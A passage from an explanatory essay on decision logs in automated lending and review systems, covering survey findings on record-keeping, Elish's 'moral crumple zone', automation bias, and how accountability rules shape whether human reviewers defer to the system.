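| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
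| Employees tried to resist or evade it | 23% |
| Records serve to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Records serve legal and regulatory compliance | 31% |

Of the 58 respondents who saw changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive, and some said their colleagues had become more careful. But one respondent had seen people make "mass changes" to records to meet their performance targets and reverse them after the audit. A manager could similarly raise a threshold for the week of an inspection and then lower it again. An inspector who checked only the current setting would miss this, but a protected configuration history would show both changes.

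The 15% figure deserves some caution, though Chappidi and colleagues read it as a sign of relatively high satisfaction with what organisations record. With 100 respondents, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 24%, and people who sign up for paid surveys may not be typical. More importantly, respondents can report only the gaps they know about. Someone who has never had to investigate a disputed decision may not notice that the threshold is missing from the log. The survey also did not include refused applicants or regulators, who might report more missing information.

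The figures on behaviour are also rough. Slightly more people reported evasion than reported any change in how employees behaved, even though evading a rule is a change in behaviour, so some respondents must have understood the questions differently. The survey is good evidence that these effects occur in a range of organisations, but weak evidence of how common they are.

### Does a detailed log put the blame on the reviewer?

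Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, and much of the early blame fell on the operators.

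Review logs could make this worse. Suppose an underwriter with 4.2 minutes for each case approves an applicant who had forged a payslip. The review entry contains the underwriter's number, the time and the word "approve". It does not name the people who decided how many reviewers to hire or how wide to make the review band, so anyone who looks for a person responsible will find only the underwriter.

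The best reply is to record the conditions under which each decision was made. If the entry also shows the length of the queue, the time allowed, the documents on the underwriter's screen and who approved the threshold, an investigator can see that any underwriter might have missed the forgery. At Three Mile Island, a record of what the panel showed was part of the operators' defence. Cigna's scorecards had a similar effect, because they showed directors handling tens of thousands of cases each, which drew attention to the company's process as well as to the doctors who signed.

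This works only if the organisation cannot leave those fields out, because it designs the log and has an interest in recording the underwriter's mistake more fully than its own staffing decisions. Reviewers should therefore be able to see their own entries and add a comment, such as "no time to verify payslip", before any dispute begins. Applicants and outside auditors can usually work with an identifier such as "underwriter 27" instead of a name.

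### Do watched reviewers defer more?

The other objection is that a log of every click is workplace surveillance. Nearly half of the respondents to Chappidi and colleagues' survey said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some described employees who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Only 18% worried that somebody might reuse the data for another purpose.

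Surveillance could also make the reviews themselves worse. A reviewer who confirms a wrong proposal can say that the system made the same mistake, while one who wrongly overrides it has nobody to share the blame with. Suppose an underwriter expects three times as much trouble for a wrong override as for a wrong confirmation. If *q* is the probability that the system is wrong, overriding is the safer choice for him only when

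3 × (1 − q) < 1 × q,

which means that *q* must be above 0.75. He would confirm a proposal that he thought had a 70% chance of being wrong. The calculation is the same as the one for a lender's threshold, but the costs are now the reviewer's own.

A lender creates this imbalance if it asks for written reasons only for overrides, or if managers discuss only overrides with their staff. It can reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of confirmations and treating a missed error as seriously as a wrong override.

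How often surveillance has this effect is unclear. The survey did not measure whether recorded reviewers agree with a system more often. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), an older experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, suggests that accountability can have the opposite effect. Volunteers in a simulated flight task made fewer errors of automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A short experiment with volunteers differs from years of monitoring at work, but it suggests that what people are held accountable for matters more than whether anyone is watching. An underwriter has a reason to check the payslips if he is judged on accuracy, but a reason to agree with the system if he is judged on speed or his number of overrides.

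Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations adopt policies to restrict the use of such records for worker surveillance. A lender could let its audit team see individual entries and give managers only totals for each team. But team totals would not show managers which reviewer misses nine out of ten planted errors and needs training. A workable rule would let managers see individual results from planted-error tests, which measure accuracy, but not the time each person spent on each file.
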